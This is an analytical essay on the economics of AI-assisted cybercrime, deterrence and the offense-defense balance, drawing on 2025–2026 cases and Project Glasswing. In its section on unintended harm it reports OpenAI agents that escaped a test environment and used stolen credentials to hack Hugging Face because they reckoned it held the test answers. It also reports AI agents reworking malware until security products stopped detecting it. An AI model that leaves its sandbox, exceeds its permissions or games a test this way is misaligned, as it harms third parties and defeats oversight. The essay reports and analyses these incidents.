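Working by hand, he attacks only the ten large businesses, breaks into one of them and makes $8,000. With AI, he attacks all 1,000, breaks into 100 and makes about $23,000. His profit nearly triples, but he has a hundred times as many victims, and 90 of them are small businesses that nobody would have bothered to attack before. If each victim spends $2,000 on cleaning up, the damage rises from $2,000 to $200,000.

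Anthropic also concludes from its cases that AI reduces the labor and skill a campaign takes while the possible gains stay about the same, so targets that were barely worth attacking become profitable. The golf courses and private academies that the Korean ring attacked look like such targets. However, the ring had attacked some organizations for a year before it adopted AI, and no published list shows which ones it attacked afterward.

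AI may also help attackers find victims worth attacking, which Herley considered the hardest part. Fagerland reproduces a typical task from the Cairn campaign, a list of shopping sites in four countries with known levels of traffic. Software had already confirmed that visitors could place orders on each site. A shop that takes orders usually handles payment details, so a program can find promising targets by checking whether a site takes orders. No similar test identifies individuals who have savings to lose and will believe a scammer.

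Competition may reduce these profits, as it does in Florêncio and Herley's model, because Cairn and Artex are free to download and many attackers will find the same weak websites. A small shop might then face five intruders instead of one.

### Collecting the money

The calculation above treats the gain as if it arrived by itself. Someone has to negotiate with the victim or find a buyer for the data, and then launder the proceeds. A more realistic condition subtracts this cost:

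> success rate × (gain per success − cost of collecting it) > cost per target

Even if AI reduced the cost per target to nothing, attackers could profit only from victims worth more than the cost of collecting from them. In the example, suppose collecting takes $150 of human work per victim. The 900 small businesses, worth $100 each, would then not be worth extorting, even if breaking in were free. The attacker might still break into them, because he can't always tell what a victim is worth until he is inside.

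People still do most of this work. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the access into money. It also found that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises. Software has started to do some of the work. Claude wrote the ransom notes in the 2025 extortion case, and an AI agent negotiated for JadePuffer. A ShinyHunters affiliate sold stolen card data through an online shop, which needs little labor per sale.

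A better ransom note may not help much if the victim has no reason to pay. The Korean ring collected from one organization in 38. If its 60 AI-assisted break-ins had cost $50 each, as in the Cairn campaign, the total would have been $3,000, about 13 times the ransom it received. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have done better by reporting flaws to two of the companies he had extorted, which paid him legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000.

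Cheap mass extortion could still work for other attackers, even though the ring failed. If each break-in costs $50 and the average demand is $7,200, an attacker breaks even when one victim in 144 pays in full. A group with a more frightening reputation or more embarrassing data could easily do better.

Attacking more victims does not necessarily bring in more money. Ransomware groups have named far more victims in recent years, but ransomware payments have shown no sustained rise. Although AI probably played little part in most of those attacks, the pattern fits the argument of Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, that greater efficiency is not the same as greater effectiveness.

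The difficulty of collecting money only partly protects victims. The people whose records the Korean ring stole, including children at the academies, have lost their privacy whether or not anyone paid. The difficulty also doesn't stop attackers who don't want money, such as the activist who published people's political affiliations, so easier break-ins let them do more harm.

More victims also mean more people who might complain to the police. The Korean investigation began in June, when one company filed a complaint, and police used their own AI system to help analyze evidence. After arresting the first five accomplices, they caught a man in his twenties who had allegedly given instructions over Telegram, a messaging app. They then identified the ringleader from records of the hacking and arrested him on October 15. He had broken into 60 more organizations since the investigation began.

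## Can the law still deter when AI does the work?

The faster a criminal attacks, the more evidence he leaves and the sooner the police may reach him. But he also does more damage before they catch him, as the South Korean ringleader did. Whether AI strengthens or weakens deterrence depends partly on how the risk of arrest grows over many attacks.

### Arrest over many attacks

Suppose each attack carries a 0.3% chance of arrest, roughly the rate that Eoyang and colleagues estimated for reported incidents. If the attacks are independent of each other, the chance of arrest after *n* attacks is

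> 1 − 0.997ⁿ

This comes to about 9% after 30 attacks and 24% after 90. The table assumes that every arrest leads to a 36-month sentence, however many attacks the person has carried out.

| Attacks | Chance of arrest | Expected time in prison | Expected time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.3 days | 3.3 days |
| 30 | 9% | 94 days | 3.1 days |
| 90 | 24% | 259 days | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1,041 days | 1.0 day |

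An attacker who goes from 30 attacks to 1,000 will almost certainly be arrested, but if the sentence is fixed, his expected punishment per attack falls by two thirds. Real sentences rise with the damage, but not in proportion.

In Becker's model, this could still protect some of the people AI puts at risk. In the earlier made-up example, AI made it profitable to attack 900 small businesses, which added 90 successful break-ins and $4,500 of profit. If each successful break-in carries a 0.3% chance of arrest, going from ten break-ins to 100 raises the attacker's expected time in prison from 32 days to 284. He would earn about $18 for each extra expected day in prison, and few people would accept that. The threat of prison would then protect small victims best, because he makes so little from each one. But it would only deter an attacker who knows the odds and lives where the police can arrest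 him.

Attacking faster also brings the arrest sooner. If each attack carries a 0.3% chance of arrest, an attacker reaches an even chance of being arrested after 231 attacks. The ringleader made about 2.5 break-ins a month before he used AI, and at that rate 231 attacks take almost eight years. At his later rate of 41 a month, they take less than six months. He reaches the same chance of arrest much sooner, but after the same number of victims.

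A faster attacker also hits more victims while the police investigate. The South Korean police took about four months to arrest him after the first complaint. In that time, an attacker who breaks into 2.5 organizations a month adds ten victims, while one who breaks into 41 a month adds 164.

But the chance per attack may not stay at 0.3%. If attacks rise tenfold and the police can investigate only as many as before, it could fall to 0.03%. Launching 300 attacks would then carry the same 9% risk that launching 30 did. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because one investigation of a prolific attacker can cover hundreds of victims.

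### What AI companies can see

Records kept by AI companies could raise the chance of arrest. A victim's own logs often show only an internet address, which may belong to somebody else's hijacked computer. A user's conversations with an AI system can help prove intent, because they record what he wanted in his own words, and the company may also have payment details that help identify him. In 2025, American prosecutors cited a man's ChatGPT prompts when they charged him with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles.

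The companies can also punish users directly by banning them, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts it analyzed. A ban can come within days, whereas courts take years. But a banned user loses little more than the price of another account, so a ban is a serious threat only if the company also informs the police and the police can reach the user.

How much the police can learn depends on how the attacker got access to the model.

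| Access | Who holds the records | Problem for the police |
|---|---|---|
| His own account | The AI company | He may have given a false name |
| A stolen account | The AI company | The account belongs to the victim of the theft |
| A reseller | The reseller; the AI company may see only the reseller's account | The reseller may keep no records or ignore foreign police |
| An open-weight model on a rented server | The hosting company has payment and traffic records | The attacker controls the conversations |
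| An open-weight model on his own computer | Only the attacker | They must find the computer first |

The political activist in Anthropic's September report used stolen accounts for a month. Anthropic could see and stop the activity, but the accounts were registered to other people, so the registration details didn't identify the person to arrest.

### How good are open-weight models?

Schneier expects AI companies' monitoring to achieve little. He argues that models people can run on their own computers, especially several working together, are "just as good" as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, so he thinks having models report malicious users to the authorities would gain "a few months at best".

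Taken literally, the first claim is wrong. The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months, and many of the strongest open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. Members of criminal forums who tried open-weight models also found them worse than closed ones.

Schneier is more accurate about what an attacker needs. If open-weight models are six months behind closed ones, attackers can now do anything a closed model could do six months ago, without the closed model's guardrails or records. An attacker might need the newest model to find new flaws in well-defended software, but not to break into badly maintained websites.

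His "few months" is also about right for the delay, but the delay starts again with each new ability. As long as open-weight models stay behind, companies can monitor how people use each important advance during its first months. That helps against the most difficult attacks but does little about the ordinary ones, which make up most of cybercrime.

### The South Korean bank breaches

A series of breaches at South Korean banks, revealed on September 30, 2026, involved several of these ways to avoid identification. According to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026), the attacks exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Officials believed the attacker had used Artex, the attack framework that the ringleader of the separate data-theft group also used.

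The attacks were fast and broad, but did limited damage. Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 of its customers, while KB Kookmin reported 119 and Hana 89. By comparison, a breach at the retailer Coupang a year earlier affected 33 million people. According to a professor quoted in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026), the attacker got into supporting networks, which are less secure than the banks' core systems.

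The addresses behind the attacks led to at least 12 countries. Police said that most of the 28 addresses they had identified served to hide the attacker's real trail (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

The best lead came from the attacker's own use of AI. The security company CrowdStrike found histories of his Claude Code sessions in directories he had left open on the Internet. In one session, he asked for a security researcher's résumé listing his break-in work. He gave his age as 26, his university as South China University of Technology and his home as Maoming, in Guangdong province. But he had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make him 19.

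CrowdStrike also found the Telegram account name from the résumé in other sessions, including an attack on a Chinese payment platform (서, *금융권 해킹 범인, 중국 거주 26세 추정…AI에 입력한 개인정보가 단서*, 2026). This suggests that one person was behind the attacks, but it doesn't prove who he is. CrowdStrike had only "moderate confidence" that he spoke Chinese and probably wanted money (Reuters, *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*, 2026).

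No AI company supplied this evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacker ran Artex mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he probably reached through a reseller. In some Claude Code sessions he used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6 instead of Claude. DeepSeek and Zhipu have both released the weights of many of their models, but he apparently found it easier to buy access to the main model than to run it himself, so someone else may have records of his work.

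His mistake also shows that running a model privately doesn't guarantee anonymity. An AI coding tool needs notes about its task and may store them in plain language. A careful criminal can delete them, but one who leaves the work to the tool may not know what it has saved.

Investigators had not identified him by October 9. The police had opened a preliminary inquiry on October 1 and assigned 28 people to it. *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화* (서, 2026) reports that the police then expanded the team to 43 and began working with other countries to block the attack servers. Nine days is too short to judge an investigation, since the police needed months to find the ringleader in their own country.

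If the suspect really is a Chinese citizen in Guangdong, identifying him may not be enough to get him punished. Chinese law forbids the extradition of citizens, so South Korea would depend on China to prosecute him. China may have its own reason to do so if he also attacked the Chinese payment platform.

The résumé also matters for deterrence because someone who wants a job in security has a career to lose. Booter operators with similar prospects seemed to respond to police pressure. If the résumé is genuine, the bank hacker either thought he was safe or expected to impress employers.

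### Young offenders in Japan

Japanese police have caught several people who used AI for computer crime. In October 2024, a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man with no IT training who had used chatbots to help him write ransomware. The court gave him a suspended three-year sentence. There was no sign that his ransomware had harmed anyone, but Japan punishes people for creating malicious software even if they never use it.

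In February 2025, police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of breaking into customers' accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. They allegedly bought billions of leaked IDs and passwords, tested them with a program they had used ChatGPT to improve, and opened phone lines in the customers' names, intending to sell the lines. In December, police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack on a chain of internet cafés that may have exposed about seven million customer records. He had also used ChatGPT, but he had taught himself programming as a child and won a prize in a security contest.

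These cases fit the evidence that AI helps skilled people most. The man with no training produced a program that apparently hurt nobody, and the experienced 17-year-old was accused of the largest breach. But three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and they would not include a beginner who was never caught.

All five lived where the police investigating them could arrest them. Existing offenses such as unauthorized access covered what they did, so prosecutors didn't need a new law about AI. The law can still punish this kind of offender after the crime.

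It is less clear that the law deters teenagers before they offend. Japan does not hold children under 14 criminally responsible, and family courts deal with most older minors in closed hearings that emphasize rehabilitation. There are good reasons for this approach, but closed hearings mean that teenagers seldom hear what happened to offenders their age.

A cheaper approach, modelled on the British advertisements about booters, could be for AI systems to warn users who ask for help breaking into an account. The warning might stop a teenager who thinks of hacking as a game, but another might take it as a challenge and look for a model that doesn't give warnings.

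### Harm that nobody intended

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to KQED, they were taking a test of their hacking ability and worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company.

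The Hugging Face attack was not AI misuse, because nobody used the agents to harm anyone, and the same appears to be true of the Medicare breach. But for the victims, both incidents were much like ordinary intrusions, and a person who did the same thing deliberately would be committing a crime.

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. The main American hacking statute applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Morris met that test because he meant his worm to enter other people's computers. OpenAI's staff apparently didn't mean their agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. One part of the statute covers damage that an intruder causes recklessly, but the access must still be intentional.

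An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be prosecuted, and it has nothing to lose from a prison sentence. American prosecutors can charge a company, but they generally have to show that someone acting for it committed the crime with the necessary intent.

California's civil complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. In a criminal case, the outcome could depend on whether an employee ignored the signs or missed them. An employee who missed them was at most careless, while one who understood them and let the agents continue would be much closer to intending what followed.

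Australia's federal criminal code makes it easier to attribute intent to a company. Prosecutors can do so by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, even if no senior manager ordered the offense. They would still have to connect that culture to the particular break-in.

None of this is much help to a hacker who uses AI on purpose. Someone who tells an agent to break into a shop intends the break-in, just as if he had run an ordinary program. The hacker behind the Cairn campaign couldn't defend himself by saying he had typed fewer than 100 characters. The case would be harder if a user told an agent only to make money and didn't ask how. If the agent stole, prosecutors would need evidence that he expected it to, such as logs he had read or earlier thefts he had accepted. As agents need less instruction, more defendants may be able to argue that they didn't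 expect the crime.

### Can lawsuits deter developers?

Civil law can apply to careless conduct without proof that anyone meant to hack. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices the state considers risky. No court has ruled on these allegations.

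OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. If every lab knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an incident, though OpenAI's complaint about the choice of defendant may be fair.

AI developers ought to be easier to deter than hackers. A large AI company has a known address, money to pay damages and a reputation with customers and investors. It also can't quickly move its data centers to another country to avoid a lawsuit.

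The threat of damages still depends on whether outsiders find out what happened. Suppose a developer could spend $4 million to prevent an intrusion that would do $10 million of damage. If victims trace only one such intrusion in four to the developer, it can expect to pay $2.5 million in damages, so it saves money by doing nothing. Courts would have to award $40 million in each case that reached them for the expected payment to equal the damage.

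An AI company can report its users to the authorities, but it also holds most of the evidence against itself. In practice, both OpenAI and government officials have learned of incidents late. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion into its systems, and California says OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australian officials about the Medicare breach, and then wrote to a generic public email address. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

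The size of the penalty is just as uncertain. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which would not deter a large AI company. Counting each misleading statement to a customer could produce a far larger sum. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants, California courts counted the company's misleading communications one by one and ordered it to pay $302 million.

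OpenAI changed its behavior before California sued. In August, it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A coalition of 15 states had pressed OpenAI for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. After the criticism in Australia, OpenAI began to require quick notice to organizations its agents had breached, and it cited one case in which it gave notice within 48 hours.

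Fear of liability may have contributed to these changes, but so may embarrassment, worry about the next incident, or a planned stock market listing. We can't tell from the sequence of events which of these played a part.

Liability is weaker when a criminal misuses somebody else's AI system. The developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm, and American courts often accept this unless the crime was foreseeable. Liability is weaker still when the developer is a lone programmer. Li Puhua, the Chinese engineer who developed Artex, meant it to help organizations find their own security weaknesses, according to 정 (2026), *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구*. A South Korean bank that sued him would have to persuade a court that he was responsible, and he probably couldn't pay for the damage.

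### Punishment or limits on access

Li's restrictions on Artex came too late to stop it from spreading. After the bank breaches, he added a ban on malicious use to its guidelines. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that he then stopped releasing public versions. But the count of Artex control panels showed that existing copies kept spreading.

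In the Misuse Chain that Anderljung and Hazell describe for the research organization GovAI, this was an attempt to intervene at the first stage, access, after the harm had begun. Arresting the bank hacker would intervene at the last stage. An AI company that spots an attack in progress and closes the account intervenes between those two stages.

Limits on access can stop people who aren't deterred by the threat of punishment, such as a teenager who ignores the risk, a ransomware leader in Moscow or an activist who is willing to go to prison. They can also stop an attack before there is a victim. However, they also block legitimate uses, such as repairing one's own systems.

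In the made-up example from the beginning, AI raised the number of people able to attack from 2,000 to 20,000. If restrictions kept nine out of ten newcomers from gaining the ability, only 3,800 people would be able to attack, and deterring half of them, as before, would leave 1,900 active attackers. To get the same result by punishment alone, the law would have to deter 90.5% of the 20,000, and nothing in the booter studies suggests that police can do that.

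The two approaches can also support each other. Anderljung and Hazell's list of possible restrictions includes making AI output traceable to its user. A company that checks its customers' identities before giving them hacking tools keeps some criminals out and makes the others easier to arrest.

The restriction lasts only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability or steals the closed one. Even a temporary restriction may be useful if defenders get the capability first. Anthropic tried to arrange this in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

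## Does the same AI help defenders enough to compensate?

A head start for defenders matters because a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an intruder as to the software's maker. Both sides could also use Metasploit, but it only collected known attacks, whereas AI can discover new ones. The outcome depends on who looks first, how long the maker takes to write a fix, and how long users take to install it.

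Suppose a software maker finds a flaw on day 0 and releases a fix on day 14, and a hospital installs it on day 57. An intruder who finds the same flaw on day 5 can use it against the hospital for 52 days. AI can help both the maker and the intruder find the flaw sooner, and it can help the maker write the fix, but the hospital still has to install it. Once the fix is published, other attackers can study it to find the flaw.

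### A finite number of flaws

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who benefits when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. Its model counts "zero days", flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not.

Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random. The chance that they find the same one is only one in ten, so the attacker probably has a flaw that the defender missed. As both sides search harder, the attacker at first collects more such flaws. But there are only ten to find. Once the defender knows about eight of them, few are left for the attacker, and once the defender knows about all ten, the attacker has nothing, however much he spends. In symbols,

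> expected zero days = A × (N − D) / N

where N is the number of flaws in the program, A is the number the attacker finds and D is the number the defender finds. More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers when effort is low and defenders when it is high.

The model assumes, for simplicity, that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. If both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better. New flaws are a bigger problem, because programmers change most software constantly. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively only if they can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

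The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but someone still has to fix it. The last column of this table shows the results without that assumption for a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Usable if defenders fix 40% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
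| 8 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.0 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the attacker's position starts to get worse once the tools both sides use can find more than half of the flaws. If defenders fix less than half of what they find, every improvement in the tools leaves the attacker more flaws to exploit. The argument that AI will eventually favor defense therefore depends on defenders fixing flaws as much as on finding them.

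### Detection and deception

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, thinks AI favors defense for a different reason. Intruders rely on deception to get in unnoticed, manipulate the system and stay hidden, while defenders have to detect them. Maschmeyer argues that AI models are very good at detection but struggle to produce the original, cunning behavior that distinguishes the best hackers. Automation therefore makes defenders faster and more effective, but makes attackers faster without much improving their effectiveness. He expects this "Automation Gap" to widen as the stakes rise, because large organizations have more data for AI to analyze.

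One of his examples is a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 to attack about 30 organizations. AI did 80–90% of the work, but the group got into only a few of its targets. It relied mostly on well-known tools, which good security products can recognize. Another example is a small group that used more than 1,000 prompts to Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. A month earlier, a group working without AI had taken more than 15 times as much from the same government.

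A high failure rate matters much less to a criminal who will take any victim than to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry. The Cairn campaign failed against about 92% of its targets and still broke into more than 100 companies. The Mexican comparison involves only two incidents, and the amount of data stolen is weak evidence of how hard it was to get.

Maschmeyer's article appeared on April 8, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and some later evidence counts against it. In a case Anthropic described in September, AI agents kept rebuilding a suspected Russian spy's malware until security products no longer detected it. Evading detection is a form of deception, and the AI did it for a capable attacker, the kind Maschmeyer expected to gain least. He thinks today's language models are inherently weak at deception, but this case suggests that an attacker can partly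 overcome that weakness by having a model retry until it succeeds.

His point about detection still matters, because fixing software faster doesn't stop scams that persuade people to send money, which account for most of the losses reported to the FBI. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a thief took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single success, reported by the company that sells the model, but it shows how defenders could use AI against crimes that don't involve a software flaw.

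Maschmeyer doesn't expect all defenders to benefit. He predicts a major boost to cybercrime against small organizations that can't afford advanced defenses, and he warns that attackers may still win if bureaucracy keeps defenders from installing fixes.

### Organizations that are slow to patch

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the fullest account of these victims. It uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for companies with old software, too few security staff and slow updates. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

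Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been a fairly sensible bet while attackers had little interest in most companies. AI removes that protection by lowering the cost of attacking each company. Many companies will probably react too late, since they tend to spend much more on security only after a successful attack. They also rarely have to pay for the harm to customers whose data they lose.

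This is a good reply to anyone who predicts from the Garfinkel and Dafoe model that defense will win, because the model's later stages require defenders to keep investing. A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose criminals attack each of 1,000 companies once a year and succeed 10% of the time. AI then raises the number of attacks tenfold. One hundred companies adopt AI defenses that cut the success rate of attacks on them to 1%, and the other 900 change nothing.

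| Companies | Number | Break-ins a year before AI | Break-ins a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt AI defenses | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Change nothing | 900 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 910 |

Companies that use AI defenses fully offset the help AI gives attackers, but the total still rises ninefold. Researchers who studied only the 100 well-run companies would conclude that AI had not changed the balance between attackers and defenders.

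Companies were already falling behind on fixing software flaws before the models of 2026 appeared. The latest yearly analysis of data breaches by Verizon, the telecommunications company, covers November 2024 to October 2025. For the first time in the report's 19 years, attackers got in more often through software flaws than through stolen credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Information Security Buzz reports that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43.

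The drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies were making less effort, since CPO Magazine adds that they had 50% more critical flaws to patch. A company that fixed 38 of 100 flaws one year and 39 of 150 the next would show the same drop from 38% to 26%. If companies can only install a certain number of fixes a year, AI that finds more flaws will add to the backlog of unpatched flaws unless it also helps install the fixes.

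CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, concludes that there is "no single answer" to whether AI will favor attack or defense, because attackers and defenders have too many goals and ways of reaching them. AI could take over tasks that now overwhelm defenders. If it does so reliably, and defenders keep up with newly discovered flaws, CSET thinks defenders could gain more than attackers, because they can delay and obstruct intruders. But AI also gives defenders more to protect, and AI components are often vulnerable.

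Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other computer systems. The software's makers had released fixes for the five flaws Alt Security had made public, but not yet for many of the others. A company that installs an AI assistant to improve its security may therefore give intruders another way in.

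### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, is the largest test so far of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public and gave it to about 50 organizations, most of which make software that many others depend on. It also offered up to $100 million in credits for its models. In June, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

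By May 22, the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, Firefox had been far from the point where defenders have found nearly all the flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so we can't tell how close Firefox is to that point now.

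Mozilla can assign paid staff to fix its browser, but much of the Internet depends on open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself searched this software for vulnerabilities, and its progress there has been much slower. The table uses figures that Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard on November 2.

| Stage | Number of flaws | Share of those reported |
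|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 | — |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 100% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 | 12% |

The biggest loss comes before anyone contacts a maintainer, because people can't check possible flaws as fast as Claude finds them. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Maintainers can't keep up either. Several told Anthropic in the spring that they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

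Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports about it and rated six as low in severity, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. VulnCheck is much more critical of the project than Anthropic is. It counts only 217 fixes because it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers about a fifth of the findings.

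Schneier (2026) was also suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* in June, he welcomed the discoveries but noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and he objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic is waiting because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, which is fair, but the delay means outsiders can't check most of the claims.

The record is better where companies repair their own code and don't need to persuade a volunteer to make the fix. In three weeks, customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports many more repairs inside Anthropic's own systems.

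A fix rate of 12% is far below the 50% at which more searching by both sides could start to favor defenders. The rate will probably rise, since many of the reports are recent and some may be wrong. But for now, an attacker with a comparable model could search the same open-source code and find many of the flaws still unfixed.

VulnCheck's count of duplicates suggests a realistic danger that attackers will find flaws before they are repaired. Anthropic's ledger marked two findings as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw too. If different people's tools often find the same flaws, a repair is more likely to remove something an attacker would have used, but a flaw still awaiting repair is also more likely to be known to an attacker already.

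Attackers have so far made little use of these discoveries. VulnCheck knows of 442 published flaws that Anthropic found, and of attacks using only two of them. This is reassuring about the published flaws, but it is much weaker evidence about the thousands Anthropic hasn't published, because an attacker exploiting one of those wouldn't have to hurry to beat a fix.

### How long the head start lasted

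Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders an advantage only if it could do things that other models could not. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. The older trend would have reached the same level around November 2026.

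The improvement at finding flaws is less certain. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. After the maintainers of curl had used several other AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in its initial scan. If other models are almost as good at finding flaws, the restriction mainly denied attackers a better tool for writing exploits.

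In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute also reports a big improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. However, Quinn notes in the technology site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The restriction on this class of model lasted nine weeks. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also public by then, roughly matched an early version of Mythos Preview on hacking tests, but not the stronger version Anthropic's partners used.

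A nine-week head start is barely long enough to fix a flaw on half of the affected machines. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If users then take Verizon's median of 43 days to install the patch, half of them have it after 57 days. A flaw that a partner found in the first week could be gone from half of the affected machines before June 9, but one found in May could not. Software makers usually get up to 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. If they use all of that time and users take another 43 days, half of the machines are fixed after 133 days, more than twice the length of the head start.

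Safeguards can extend defenders' head start until criminals get around them or an open-weight model catches up. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to have comparable models soon, and warned that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Less than three weeks later, it judged that its own safeguards were good enough.

Governments also expected the advantage to be short. On June 22, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defense, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." In their view, AI will improve defense "over time" but already makes attacks faster, larger in scale and more sophisticated. This is close to Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction, although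 the agencies gave no figures to support it.

Most of the agencies' advice would have been just as sensible ten years earlier. They told organizations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can access important systems and practice for a breach, and they acknowledged that none of this was new. They also recommended using AI to find flaws and unusual behavior, but a small company can take most of the other steps without AI.

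### Are attackers using new flaws sooner?

If AI were helping attackers more than defenders, attackers should be exploiting new flaws faster and in greater numbers. Garrity (2026) looked for both effects in VulnCheck's data for *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* and found mixed results.

| Measure | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack | 120 days | 80 days |
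| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 28.9% | 23.4% |

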